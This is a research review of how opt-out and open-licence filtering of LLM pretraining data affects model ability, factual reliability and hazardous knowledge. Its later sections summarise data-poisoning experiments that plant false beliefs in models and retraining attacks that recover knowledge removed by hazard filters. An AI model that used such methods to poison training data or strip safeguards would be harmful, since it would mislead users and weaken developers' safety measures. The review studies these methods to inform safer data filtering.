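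These results show that a developer with only open text can recover some abilities by adding practice material. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, where MixtureVitae did little or no better than the Comma dataset, seem harder to raise this way. The results don't show that open text is better for mathematics, because most of the unlicensed corpora in the comparison contain few worked problems, and a developer could add MixtureVitae's worked problems to FineWeb-Edu. A fair test of the licence rule would compare that combined corpus with MixtureVitae, and neither paper includes it.

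### Why the two comparisons with the Pile disagree

In the small test by Kandpal and colleagues, models trained on the Comma dataset scored higher than those trained on the Pile (39.2 versus 38.0). In the longer runs by Nezhurina and colleagues, models trained on the Pile scored higher (54 versus 50). Both teams used 1.7-billion-parameter models, so model size does not explain the reversal.

The way the Common Pile team chose their mix probably explains part of it. They set the weight of each large source by training small models and scoring them on a set of benchmarks, then compared whole corpora on the same benchmarks. This tuned the Comma dataset to those benchmarks, while the Pile kept the mix its makers had chosen in 2020.

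The tests also differed. Kandpal and colleagues left out Winogrande because the Comma dataset contains training examples from it. The later comparison includes Winogrande, which may make the Comma dataset look better than it is, but it also adds COPA, LAMBADA and BoolQ. About 62 per cent of the answers in BoolQ are "yes", so the Comma model's score of 62 is no better than always answering "yes".

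Training settings may have pushed the two teams' results in opposite directions. The Common Pile team doubled the weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, because this slightly improved scores. They suggest it helped with the heavy repetition in their corpus. The later team tuned its settings on web text.

Finally, 28 billion tokens is a very short training run. Every model in the small test scored below 30 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, so the test could show little difference between corpora. The longer comparison deserves more weight because it is closer to how developers train real models, although even 300 billion tokens is short by current standards.

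### Languages with little open text

Most languages have a much narrower choice of open text than English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) collects 154.6 billion tokens of German from 41 sources. News and cultural works make up 82 per cent, most of it historical, including newspapers dating back to 1671. Scientific text makes up 0.5 per cent and economic text less than 0.1 per cent, so a model trained only on this corpus would learn a lot of old-fashioned German but very little about modern science. Much of the text comes from scanned pages, and some scanning errors remain after cleaning. The team started from the German part of Common Corpus, but stricter licence and quality checks reduced that part from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion.

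Newer projects have the same difficulty. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) combines 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training corpus contained with 207 billion tokens of English and 232 billion of code, so Dutch is a small part of a corpus meant to put Dutch first. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes several models trained from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Old text suits that project, which aims to build models limited to a historical period, but it would be a poor basis for a general assistant.

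Some developers use "open" more loosely. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) presents Soofi S, whose developers promise to release the model's parameters, code and a full account of its sources. Most of its training text comes from public datasets that Nvidia built largely from web crawls. Anyone can download those datasets, but an open licence on a collection does not cover the individual documents inside it, as Kandpal and colleagues explain. An open-licence filter would therefore remove much of Soofi S's training text.

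## Whether exclusion makes models less reliable about facts

A model gives a wrong answer either because it lacks a fact and makes something up, or because it has learned something false. Exclusion could plausibly cause both. A filter may remove the only pages that contain a fact. And if accurate publishers refuse AI training more often than inaccurate ones, a larger share of the remaining text will be false. Researchers have good evidence about which publishers refuse, but very little about how those refusals affect a model's answers.

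### Reputable news sites refuse far more often

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) checked whether the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites fully disallowed any of 63 AI crawlers. The sites came from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sources by hand. A site counted as misinformation only if it was rated poorly for both factual reporting and credibility.

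Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, the shares were 23 per cent for reputable sites and 4.6 per cent for misinformation sites. By January 2024, the share of reputable sites had risen to half.

Popular sites of all kinds refuse AI crawlers more often, so reputable news sites might refuse them more often than misinformation sites only because they are more popular. Of the 14 misinformation sites that the researchers could reach among the world's 10,000 most popular sites, ten did not fully refuse any AI crawler. This sample is too small to settle the matter, but it suggests that popularity is not the whole explanation.

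Some sites also block crawlers at the server, regardless of their robots.txt rules. When the researchers requested pages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8 per cent of reputable sites and 25.6 per cent of misinformation sites appeared to block them. Misinformation sites are therefore less open to new crawls than their robots.txt files suggest. Server blocking does not affect an opt-out filter, which works on pages a crawler has already saved.

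### How far the mix could shift

Suppose a filter drops every site that refuses at least one AI crawler, and suppose all sites hold the same amount of text. The filter then keeps 90.9 per cent of the misinformation and 40.0 per cent of the reputable news, so the ratio of misinformation to reputable news rises by a factor of

```
0.909 / 0.400 ≈ 2.3
```

The sample had 493 misinformation sites and 3,179 reputable sites with a robots.txt file, or about 16 misinformation sites for every 100 reputable ones. After filtering, 448 misinformation sites and 1,271 reputable sites would remain, or about 35 for every 100.

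Almost all of this rise comes from losing reputable text. If the filter removes 8 per cent of the whole corpus, as it did with FineWeb-Edu, and the developer trains for the same number of tokens, each remaining page makes up slightly more of the training. The model then trains on 99 per cent as much misinformation as before (0.909 / 0.92), but on fewer than half as many pages from reputable news sites.

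The factor depends on which refusals the developer follows. The table shows the same calculation for individual crawler names, using the shares Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found in May 2025.

| Refusals the filter follows | Reputable sites removed | Misinformation sites removed | Rise in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 63 names | 60.0% | 9.1% | 2.3 times |
| GPTBot only | 52.5% | 4.8% | 2.0 times |
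| CCBot only | 48.3% | 3.1% | 1.9 times |
| Google-Extended only | 43.7% | 3.1% | 1.7 times |
| ClaudeBot only | 42.2% | 3.0% | 1.7 times |

Many sites refuse only some companies. Lawenda found that 20 to 42 per cent of the Central European sites that refuse AI crawlers by name, depending on the country, name only one operator's crawlers. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues surveyed 582,281 robots.txt files and counted 5,880 conflicts between a site's rules for an AI company's own crawler and its rules for Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. A company can therefore obtain through Common Crawl some of the text that its own crawler may not fetch.

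The assumption that all sites are equally large is also wrong, and the real shift could be larger or smaller than 2.3. It is larger if the newspapers that refuse have bigger archives than those that don't. Republished articles make it smaller, because a *New York Times* report copied onto a blog can still enter the corpus. Quality filters probably make it smaller too. FineWeb-Edu's educational scoring should exclude many conspiracy sites, though none of these studies measures how many get through. If misinformation sites supply very little of a corpus, they will still supply very little after the ratio doubles.

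### A measured shift in state media

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured a related shift in an actual corpus. They searched FineWeb for pages from state media, which are news outlets that a government owns, operates or heavily influences. These range from editorially independent outlets, such as the BBC, to state-controlled ones, such as Russia's RT.

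Controlled outlets supplied about 60 per cent of the English state-media pages from late 2016 to mid-2024, and 93 per cent by mid-2025. The ratio of controlled to independent pages rose from 1.5 to about 13. Li and colleagues attribute this rise to opt-outs, because the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less.

This shift occurs even when developers apply no opt-out filter, because Common Crawl's crawler obeys refusals and its newest crawls therefore lack these pages. A retroactive filter would probably extend the shift to the older crawls, which still contain many pages from independent broadcasters.

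The 93 per cent figure measures state control, not falsehood. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings count Voice of America as "controlled" because the rating organisation reclassified it that year. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share ends at 82 per cent. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19 per cent of all English pages in 2025, so this large shift occurred within a very small part of the corpus.

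State media's share is much larger in some smaller languages. They supplied 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of Belarusian pages in FineWeb-2, and nearly 60 per cent of those state-media pages came from controlled outlets. Losing a few independent publishers in these languages could change what a model learns about politics. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Waight and colleagues (2026) in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

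Developers can respect opt-outs and still correct for this. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda from its training text, partly by removing certain topics from the Russian-language data. They argue that Russian law suppresses other views on those topics, so whatever a crawler collects will be one-sided.

### Facts from tables and claims altered to deceive

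The most direct evidence about models' answers comes from Fan and colleagues, who trained small matched models with and without opted-out text and tested them on all six parts of the Pinocchio collection. After 100 billion tokens, the models differed little on most parts, including facts that change over time and political claims. The model trained without opted-out text did noticeably worse on facts stored in tables, lists and databases, and on claims deliberately altered to mislead a language model.

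Fan and colleagues think the loss on tables comes from mathematics, science and medical sites using many tables. They attribute the loss on altered claims to the missing newspapers, which they think help a model resist falsified facts. Both guesses are reasonable, but the researchers' other results give them little support.

The questions about tables and at least some of the altered claims come from Wikipedia articles, so the compliant corpus probably still contained the relevant facts. If the explanation is right, the model must have lost a skill, such as reading tables, rather than particular facts.

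If the newspaper explanation is right, removing every news publisher should make a model even worse at resisting false claims. Fan and colleagues do not discuss how their model without news did on altered claims, but it was no worse than the ordinary compliant model on a similar task, choosing the real continuation of a *New York Times* article over versions with small errors. Restoring news during the cooldown should also have helped, but the clearest gain across Pinocchio came from medical text. The amount of restored news was small, however.

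Chance could also explain the loss on altered claims, as in the other comparisons with one training run per corpus. The result is tentative for now, but it is worth repeating with several runs because it bears most directly on reliability.

### Rare facts that few sites publish

SimpleQA, a test OpenAI released in 2024, is better suited than general exams to showing what a filter removes. Its short questions cover obscure facts, such as an artist's date of birth, and each comes with the web pages that support the answer.

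*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a popular version of SimpleQA cleaned up at Google, leaves out the questions that would be most useful for measuring this loss. It removed every question whose supporting pages belonged to publishers that use the AI opt-out controls of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which cut the set by 30.4 per cent, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. The paper explains that the answers to such niche questions might be on very few websites. A model would lose those facts if its developer respected the opt-outs, so a high score on SimpleQA Verified cannot show that nothing was lost.

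The published scores do allow a rough estimate for the missing questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4 before the removal and 55.0 after it, on a measure that combines how many questions a model gets right with how often its attempted answers are correct. If scores averaged like ordinary percentages, which they do only approximately, the 809 removed questions would have scored

```
(2,664 × 54.4 − 1,855 × 55.0) / 809 ≈ 53
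```

A difference of two points on 809 questions could easily be chance, so Gemini did about as well on facts from publishers that opt out as on other facts. That doesn't prove opt-outs are harmless. Some of these publishers may have refused OpenAI but not Google. Google may also have trained on some of the pages before their owners refused, or Gemini may have learned the same facts from other sources.

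### What training on false text does

The shift in the news mix matters only if a higher share of false text leads to more false answers. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested this by training models on deliberate falsehoods.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest. Some statements were true (the cheetah) and the rest were plausible but false (the tiger). When a tenth of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half were false, and to more than 55 per cent when nine-tenths or more were false.

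These figures can be set beside the earlier ratio. Suppose that 10 per cent of the news reports about some claim are false, and that the false ones all come from misinformation sites and the true ones from reputable sites. After the opt-out filter, the false share is

```
(0.10 × 0.909) / (0.10 × 0.909 + 0.90 × 0.400) ≈ 0.20
```

Churina and colleagues' results at 10 and 50 per cent suggest that false answers would become somewhat more common at 20 per cent, a level they did not test. The comparison is loose because their models trained only on these statements. In ordinary pretraining, encyclopedias and textbooks would also supply the true version of many claims.

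It also matters whether the falsehoods agree with one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the share of probability that a model gave to the correct solution:

```
share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))
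```

A model that merely reproduced what it had read would score 50 per cent. When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0 per cent, so it had partly filtered them out. When the errors all followed one false rule, it scored 48.8 per cent, no better than reproducing its training text. Krestnikov found an exception for one kind of false rule but could not explain it. If the pattern holds for prose, scattered mistakes on carelessly written websites should do less harm than a single false story repeated across many sites, which is the kind of error misinformation sites often supply.

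Models also accept more false facts when they are trained on more false documents, although the effect levels off. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, trained on documents about 40 false facts, accepted 8 per cent of the facts with one document per fact, 28 per cent with 100 and only 32 per cent with 500. In the experiments of *Believe It or Not* (2025), it typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to make a model accept a false fact, and more if the fact was implausible.

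The most worrying result comes from medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens from the Pile with fake medical articles was enough to make a model more likely to spread medical errors. In a run of 100 billion tokens, that is a million tokens, or about 1,700 articles of the length they used. The fake articles all concerned a few chosen topics, and may have made up a much larger share of the training text on those topics.

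The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, and the reviewers found the harm only by reading passages the models wrote. One of these benchmarks, PubMedQA, is also the main medical test that Fan and colleagues used. A developer could therefore respect opt-outs, see no change on PubMedQA, and still have a model that gives worse medical advice.

Models that give false answers don't always act on them. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matching true ones. When asked directly, eight models gave the false answer at least 95.8 per cent of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Post-training doesn't reliably correct the effects of false training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*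 (2024) found that false preferences planted through 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data survived it.

All these experiments add false text, often at high concentrations, whereas an opt-out filter mostly removes true text and leaves the amount of false text about the same. The experiments show that the balance of true and false text can matter, but they don't show how much any model has changed because newspapers and health sites opted out.

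An open-licence filter might even make models more reliable about facts. In its supplement, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* sorts the sources in the Pile by how easily somebody could slip misinformation into them. Research papers, patents and old books count as "stable", because editors or officials check them or nobody can alter them any more. Common Crawl, GitHub and Stack Exchange count as "vulnerable". The Comma dataset relies heavily on research papers, so it should be harder to poison than a web crawl, though misinformation could still get in through its forum posts and chat logs.

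### Old text and outdated facts

Public domain text is often old, and old books contain factual claims and opinions that people have since abandoned. According to the same supplement, Project Gutenberg's books, all published before 1919, may contain outdated medical information.

A few research models have been trained only on old text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model trained only on pre-modern works in the public domain. Its developers warn that it reproduces the outlook of its sources, including offensive views on gender, ethnicity and social rank, and that it is not a reliable source on the modern world. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914. Historians want a model limited in this way because its training text contains no knowledge of later events.

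General-purpose open corpora are much less extreme. The Comma dataset contains few old books and plenty of recent text, so a model trained on it should know about vaccines and the internet. The German Commons includes centuries of newspapers, so it carries a greater risk of outdated answers. No one seems to have measured how often models trained on either corpus give them. This would be easy to test, for example by asking who holds an office that has changed hands, or which treatment doctors now recommend.

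Opt-outs can also leave outdated news in training data. Once a newspaper blocks CCBot, a developer who uses Common Crawl without a retroactive filter gets its old reports without its later corrections and updates. Applying the filter removes the old reports too. Excluding all of a newspaper's text might therefore be better for accuracy than excluding only what it published after the block, though again no experiment has compared the two.

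### Errors that come from search

Many chatbots look up web pages while they compose an answer, and those pages can be wrong too. Changing the training corpus would not necessarily fix the resulting errors. Publishers often refuse this use as well. In May 2025, 45.3 per cent of reputable news sites refused ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks for them.

Audits of finished chatbots can mix errors learned in training with errors found online. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a 2025 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which 28 per cent of responses from 11 leading models to prompts about known false claims contained false information. We can't tell from that figure alone which source the errors came from.

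Li and colleagues tested search separately by giving four models state-media articles to consult on 251 disputed territories. The articles made the models' English answers less accurate in 8 of 16 settings and more accurate in 2. Wikipedia articles improved accuracy in 7 of 8 settings, but the test counted an answer as accurate if it agreed with Wikipedia, which gave those articles an advantage. The models' training was the same throughout, so the experiment did not test the effect of opt-out filters.

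### Comparisons that are still missing

No published study appears to have compared how often two models repeat false claims in their own words when the models differ only in whether their training data included opted-out text. Fan and colleagues came closest, but in their tests a model judges statements or chooses between them. A better test would use open questions about claims that misinformation sites spread, especially about health and politics, and have people check the answers, as Alber and colleagues did.

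Researchers could also use matched models to test how exclusion affects answers about rare facts. The original SimpleQA still contains the 809 questions that Haas and colleagues removed, with links to the publishers that opted out. Researchers could ask a compliant and a non-compliant model those questions and count how often each answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. If the compliant model declined more often, it would have lost knowledge but stayed reliable, but if it gave more wrong answers, it would also have become less reliable. Models with 1.5 billion parameters would probably get too few of these questions right for a useful comparison, so the test needs larger models than anyone has yet trained in matched pairs.

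## Whether exclusion removes hazardous knowledge

A model can give accurate answers that help somebody do harm, for example with pathogens or cyberattacks. Developers can remove a good part of this hazardous knowledge with a filter designed to target it. Nobody seems to have tested whether opt-out or open-licence filters remove any of it. Simple arithmetic suggests that an opt-out filter removes little, and openly licensed corpora may contain more of the relevant science than an ordinary web crawl.

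### The standard proxy test

Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous, so researchers use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous material but harmless in itself. The biology part has 1,273 questions on subjects such as virology and genetic methods. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

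A high score shows that a model knows the background science, but not that it could guide anyone through a real project, which would also take practical skill and equipment.

Part of the score also reflects skill at taking tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right. Three large models that were shown only the answer options all picked the right one for 405 questions, so the researchers dropped those and kept the other 868. They also made a second version, with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together. They calculate the probability the model gives to each answer separately and count the most probable one as its choice.

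### A keyword list, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built a hazard filter with two stages. The first stage flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178. To make the list, they started with about 15,000 biology papers that WMDP's makers had marked as close to hazardous subjects. A language model extracted scientific terms that are unlikely to appear in general text, then checked that each was relevant to biological risks. The list still includes some terms that are common in ordinary biology, such as "bioinformatics". About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed the first stage and were not checked further.

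The second stage is a classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that examines the flagged documents and restores those it rates as harmless to the training data. It is useful because more than half of the documents the keyword list flagged in a labelled test set were harmless, although the list caught 98 per cent of the hazardous ones. Running both stages took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

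The "strong" filter deletes every document the keyword list flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of cooldown documents. The "weak" filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in the cooldown, where it removed 4.96 per cent.

Most of the documents the filter deleted from the cooldown were scientific papers, typically on biomedicine, public health and virology. Even with the classifier, it also mistakenly deleted a news report about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that Covid-19 had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

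### What the filter did to the models' scores

The team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, including a 50-billion-token cooldown. They repeated slightly more text for the filtered models so that every model trained for equally long. The table gives scores in per cent, and the last column is the average of the scores on MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in cooldown | Proxy questions, multiple choice | Proxy questions, answers scored separately | MMLU | General ability |
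|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Keywords (strong filter) | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords (weak filter) | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

When the answers were scored separately, all four filtered models did about as well as guessing. The strong filter lowered this score by 12 points, and with 1,076 questions the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points. The four models' agreement also makes chance an unlikely explanation. Chance is harder to rule out in the opt-out experiments, which used single runs.

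The filtered models scored about 10 points above chance on the multiple-choice version. They may have kept some knowledge or learned general tricks for spotting the right option. To check whether unfamiliarity with the format explained their lower scores, O'Brien and colleagues trained one filtered model and the unfiltered one on almost 99,000 practice documents with multiple-choice questions. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap remained.

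Filtering barely changed general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes from a 7-point rise on LAMBADA, a benchmark with no obvious connection to virology. Without LAMBADA, the averages are 59.0 with no filter, 58.3 with the strong filter and 59.2 with the weak one.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that a misinformed model would be even less useful to an attacker. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and on some tests it raised the proxy scores. They suspect that the invented papers taught the model the subject's vocabulary, which helped it guess.

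### How much retraining undoes the filter

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues simulated an attack by training their models on the papers that WMDP's makers had marked as close to hazardous. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The team estimated that they withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best post-training methods.

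Circuit breaking, one of those methods, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It soon stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on harmless Wikipedia articles. The same training did not change the filtered models' proxy scores, presumably because those models had little hidden knowledge to recover.

In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is a modest amount. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can do that can probably continue for longer. The team thinks good hazardous text would be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, even though they kept to fairly harmless material.

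*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) gives a much less reassuring figure. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and removed the most medical 20 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's tokens. They then trained the filtered models on biomedical papers. At 1 billion parameters, a filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of this training, perhaps twenty papers, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

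The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of papers, which depends largely on style and common vocabulary that a model can learn quickly. WMDP questions require particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had also trained on only about 21 billion tokens, so it probably had little medical knowledge and was easy for the filtered model to catch up with. Even so, a filter may be much weaker against an attacker who needs general fluency in a field than against one who needs specific facts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that relatively little retraining reverses the filter in models trained on protein sequences, though such models differ a lot from chatbots.

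Glarou and Jaggi got better results by using some of the deleted documents as negative examples. Every 50 training steps, they adjusted the model to make it slightly worse at predicting medical text. The 1-billion-parameter model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Deleting individual medical words, rather than whole documents, only about doubled the number.

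Another method, described in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), is meant to handle documents that a filter misses. It steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into a reserved set of parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training. In a test with biology articles from Wikipedia, it removed more knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other abilities.

### Knowledge that comes with the question

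Filtering training data limits what a model can recall, but the model can still understand text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers close to the hazardous subjects. They tested their models on each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements data filtering. But no combination tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. This weakness matters most for models that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could often find the paper without a model's help.

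### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic's researchers tested a broader filter, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the filter and one without, on the same number of documents. The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They describe this as a reduction of a third, because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

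```
(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33
```

The fall is well outside the stated error of 0.4 points on each score. But the unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so filtering had little knowledge to remove. Scores on code, prose and general exam questions did not fall significantly. Mathematics results were noisier, and chemistry and biology scores fell most under stricter filtering.

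They also found that a classifier that does well on test documents can still make a poor filter. Of their six classification methods, the one that did best on artificial test documents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. When they used it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained with no filter. Using the cheaper classifier alone worked best. The artificial documents were probably too unlike real web pages to show how a filter would perform.

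### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. The company wanted to avoid making freely available models more capable of cyberattacks. According to a Reuters report, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills.

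Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The share of tasks that the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent, so the cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement:

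```
(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17
```

The most likely explanation is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that learns to read unfamiliar code, run tools and fix bugs also learns much of what it needs to exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and hacking falls somewhere between the two.

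Kimi's result is also a poor guide to what filtering pretraining data could achieve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably retained whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Removing the same text before K3's pretraining might have had a larger effect.

Developers seldom describe their safety filters in detail. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large companies had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but none had explained precisely what it removed or how well the filter worked. "Safety filtering" can also refer to removing content other than hazardous knowledge. The safety filter in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers personal data and sexual content, and the developers leave detection of specific harms for later. The toxicity filter in Apertus detects abusive language, which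 virology papers rarely contain.

### What an opt-out filter would leave

The strong hazard filter removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in a web corpus, and the opt-out filter removed a similar share, 8 per cent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu. But the two filters remove different documents, and which text is removed affects hazardous knowledge far more than how much.

Imagine a corpus of a million documents, 1,000 of them hazardous. If the owners of the hazardous documents refuse AI training at the average rate, the opt-out filter removes 80 of them and leaves 920, or 92 per cent. The rest of the corpus shrinks by the same proportion. A developer who trains for the same number of tokens as before therefore shows the model just as much hazardous text:

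```
exposure after filtering = share of hazardous documents kept / share of all documents kept
                         = 0.92 / 0.92 = 1
```

The table repeats the calculation for other rates. The last row uses the keyword filter's result on its labelled test documents. The filter's true rate on the web is unknown.

| Hazardous documents removed | Left out of 1,000 | Exposure compared with before |
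|---|---|---|
| 4%, half the average refusal rate | 960 | 104% |
| 8%, the average refusal rate | 920 | 100% |
| 28%, the rate among C4's largest sources | 720 | 78% |
| 60%, the rate among reputable news sites | 400 | 43% |
| 98%, the keyword filter | 20 | 2% |

The opt-out filter removed a lot of text from several medical publishers, which could push the rate above average. BioMed Central's research journals include one on virology. But WebMD and Healthline mostly advise patients and probably contain little that would help an attacker. An opt-out filter could therefore remove some useful medical knowledge from a model, as the small medical gap suggests, without making it much safer.

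The opt-out rate could equally be below average. University departments and government agencies have less to lose from chatbots than commercial publishers do, so they may opt out less often. Small sites in general rarely opt out.

The best available clue is that the mix of topics Fan and colleagues measured barely changed after filtering, which suggests that hazardous documents are excluded at close to the average rate. If health sites had opted out at several times the average rate, health's share would have fallen noticeably. But these topics are very broad, and hazardous documents make up such a small part of each that their exclusion rate could be quite different.

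Even if many sites opt out, a model might not know much less. An opt-out filter doesn't remove copies on sites that haven't opted out, and researchers often post their journal papers in university archives too. The experiments with false facts also suggest that models learn less from each additional document on the same fact, so removing half the documents on a subject probably removes much less than half of the knowledge.

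### Dual-use science under open licences

Dual-use research is research that can serve both good and harmful ends, such as a study of how a virus infects cells. Much of it appears under open licences because scientists want others to check and build on their results, and because some large funders of medical research require a licence that permits any reuse. An open-licence filter keeps these papers, as it kept the virology paper in the opening example.

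The near-hazardous biology papers collected for WMDP, the standard hazard test, came from PubMed, the American government's index of biomedical research. The Common Pile also has a section of PubMed papers, and Glarou and Jaggi used text from that section to undo their own filter. A developer who trains on the Common Pile therefore includes from the start the kind of text that an attacker would otherwise have to add. Nobody seems to have counted how many of WMDP's papers are in the Common Pile, and some won't be, since many PubMed papers do not have an open licence.

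Research papers also contain much more near-hazardous material than web pages do. O'Brien and colleagues made an extra-weak filter that deletes a document only if the classifier rates it as more likely hazardous than not. This filter removed 0.94 per cent of the web pages in pretraining and 2.02 per cent of the 89.1 million documents in the cooldown. The cooldown included 20.5 million web pages and 31.1 million research papers. If the filter removed web pages at the same rate in both stages, and nearly everything else it removed was a paper, its rate for papers was

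```
(2.02% × 89.1 million − 0.94% × 20.5 million) / 31.1 million ≈ 5%
```

That is about five times the rate for web pages. Research papers make up about a third of the Comma dataset, so near-hazardous text could be roughly twice as common there as in an ordinary web crawl. The estimate is rough because it counts documents instead of tokens and openly licensed papers may cover different subjects from papers in general. But an open-licence filter clearly does not tend to exclude this material.

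Patents are another source, plentiful in the Common Pile but a small part of the Comma dataset. An inventor has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, so patents tend to contain more practical detail than news reports or encyclopedias. Governments can keep the most sensitive applications secret, so some of the most hazardous material is excluded before any filter is applied.

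Programmers publish many security-testing tools under open licences so that companies can check their own systems, but intruders can use the same tools. If Kimi's result is typical, removing these tools from the Comma dataset would only modestly reduce the Comma models' hacking ability, because the models would still learn to program from the rest of the code.

Some open corpora happen to lack hazardous science. The German Commons contains so little scientific text that a model trained on it alone would probably know little modern virology. It would know equally little about vaccines and antibiotics, so this gap would not help a developer who wants a safe and helpful assistant.

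### Scores that nobody has published

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published WMDP scores for the Comma models or Apertus, or a reliable figure for the share of virology papers under an open licence. The share that is free to read is a poor substitute, because many free papers do not allow reuse. During the pandemic, for instance, several publishers made their coronavirus papers free to read on temporary terms.

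We can make a guess about the models from their scores on general exams. The table lists MMLU scores alongside accuracy on the full set of WMDP biology questions, where O'Brien and colleagues measured it.

| Model | MMLU | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* | 44.9 | 52.8 |
| Comma, 2 trillion tokens | 49.8 | no score |
| OLMo 2 7B | 60.5 | 67.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 61.6 | no score |

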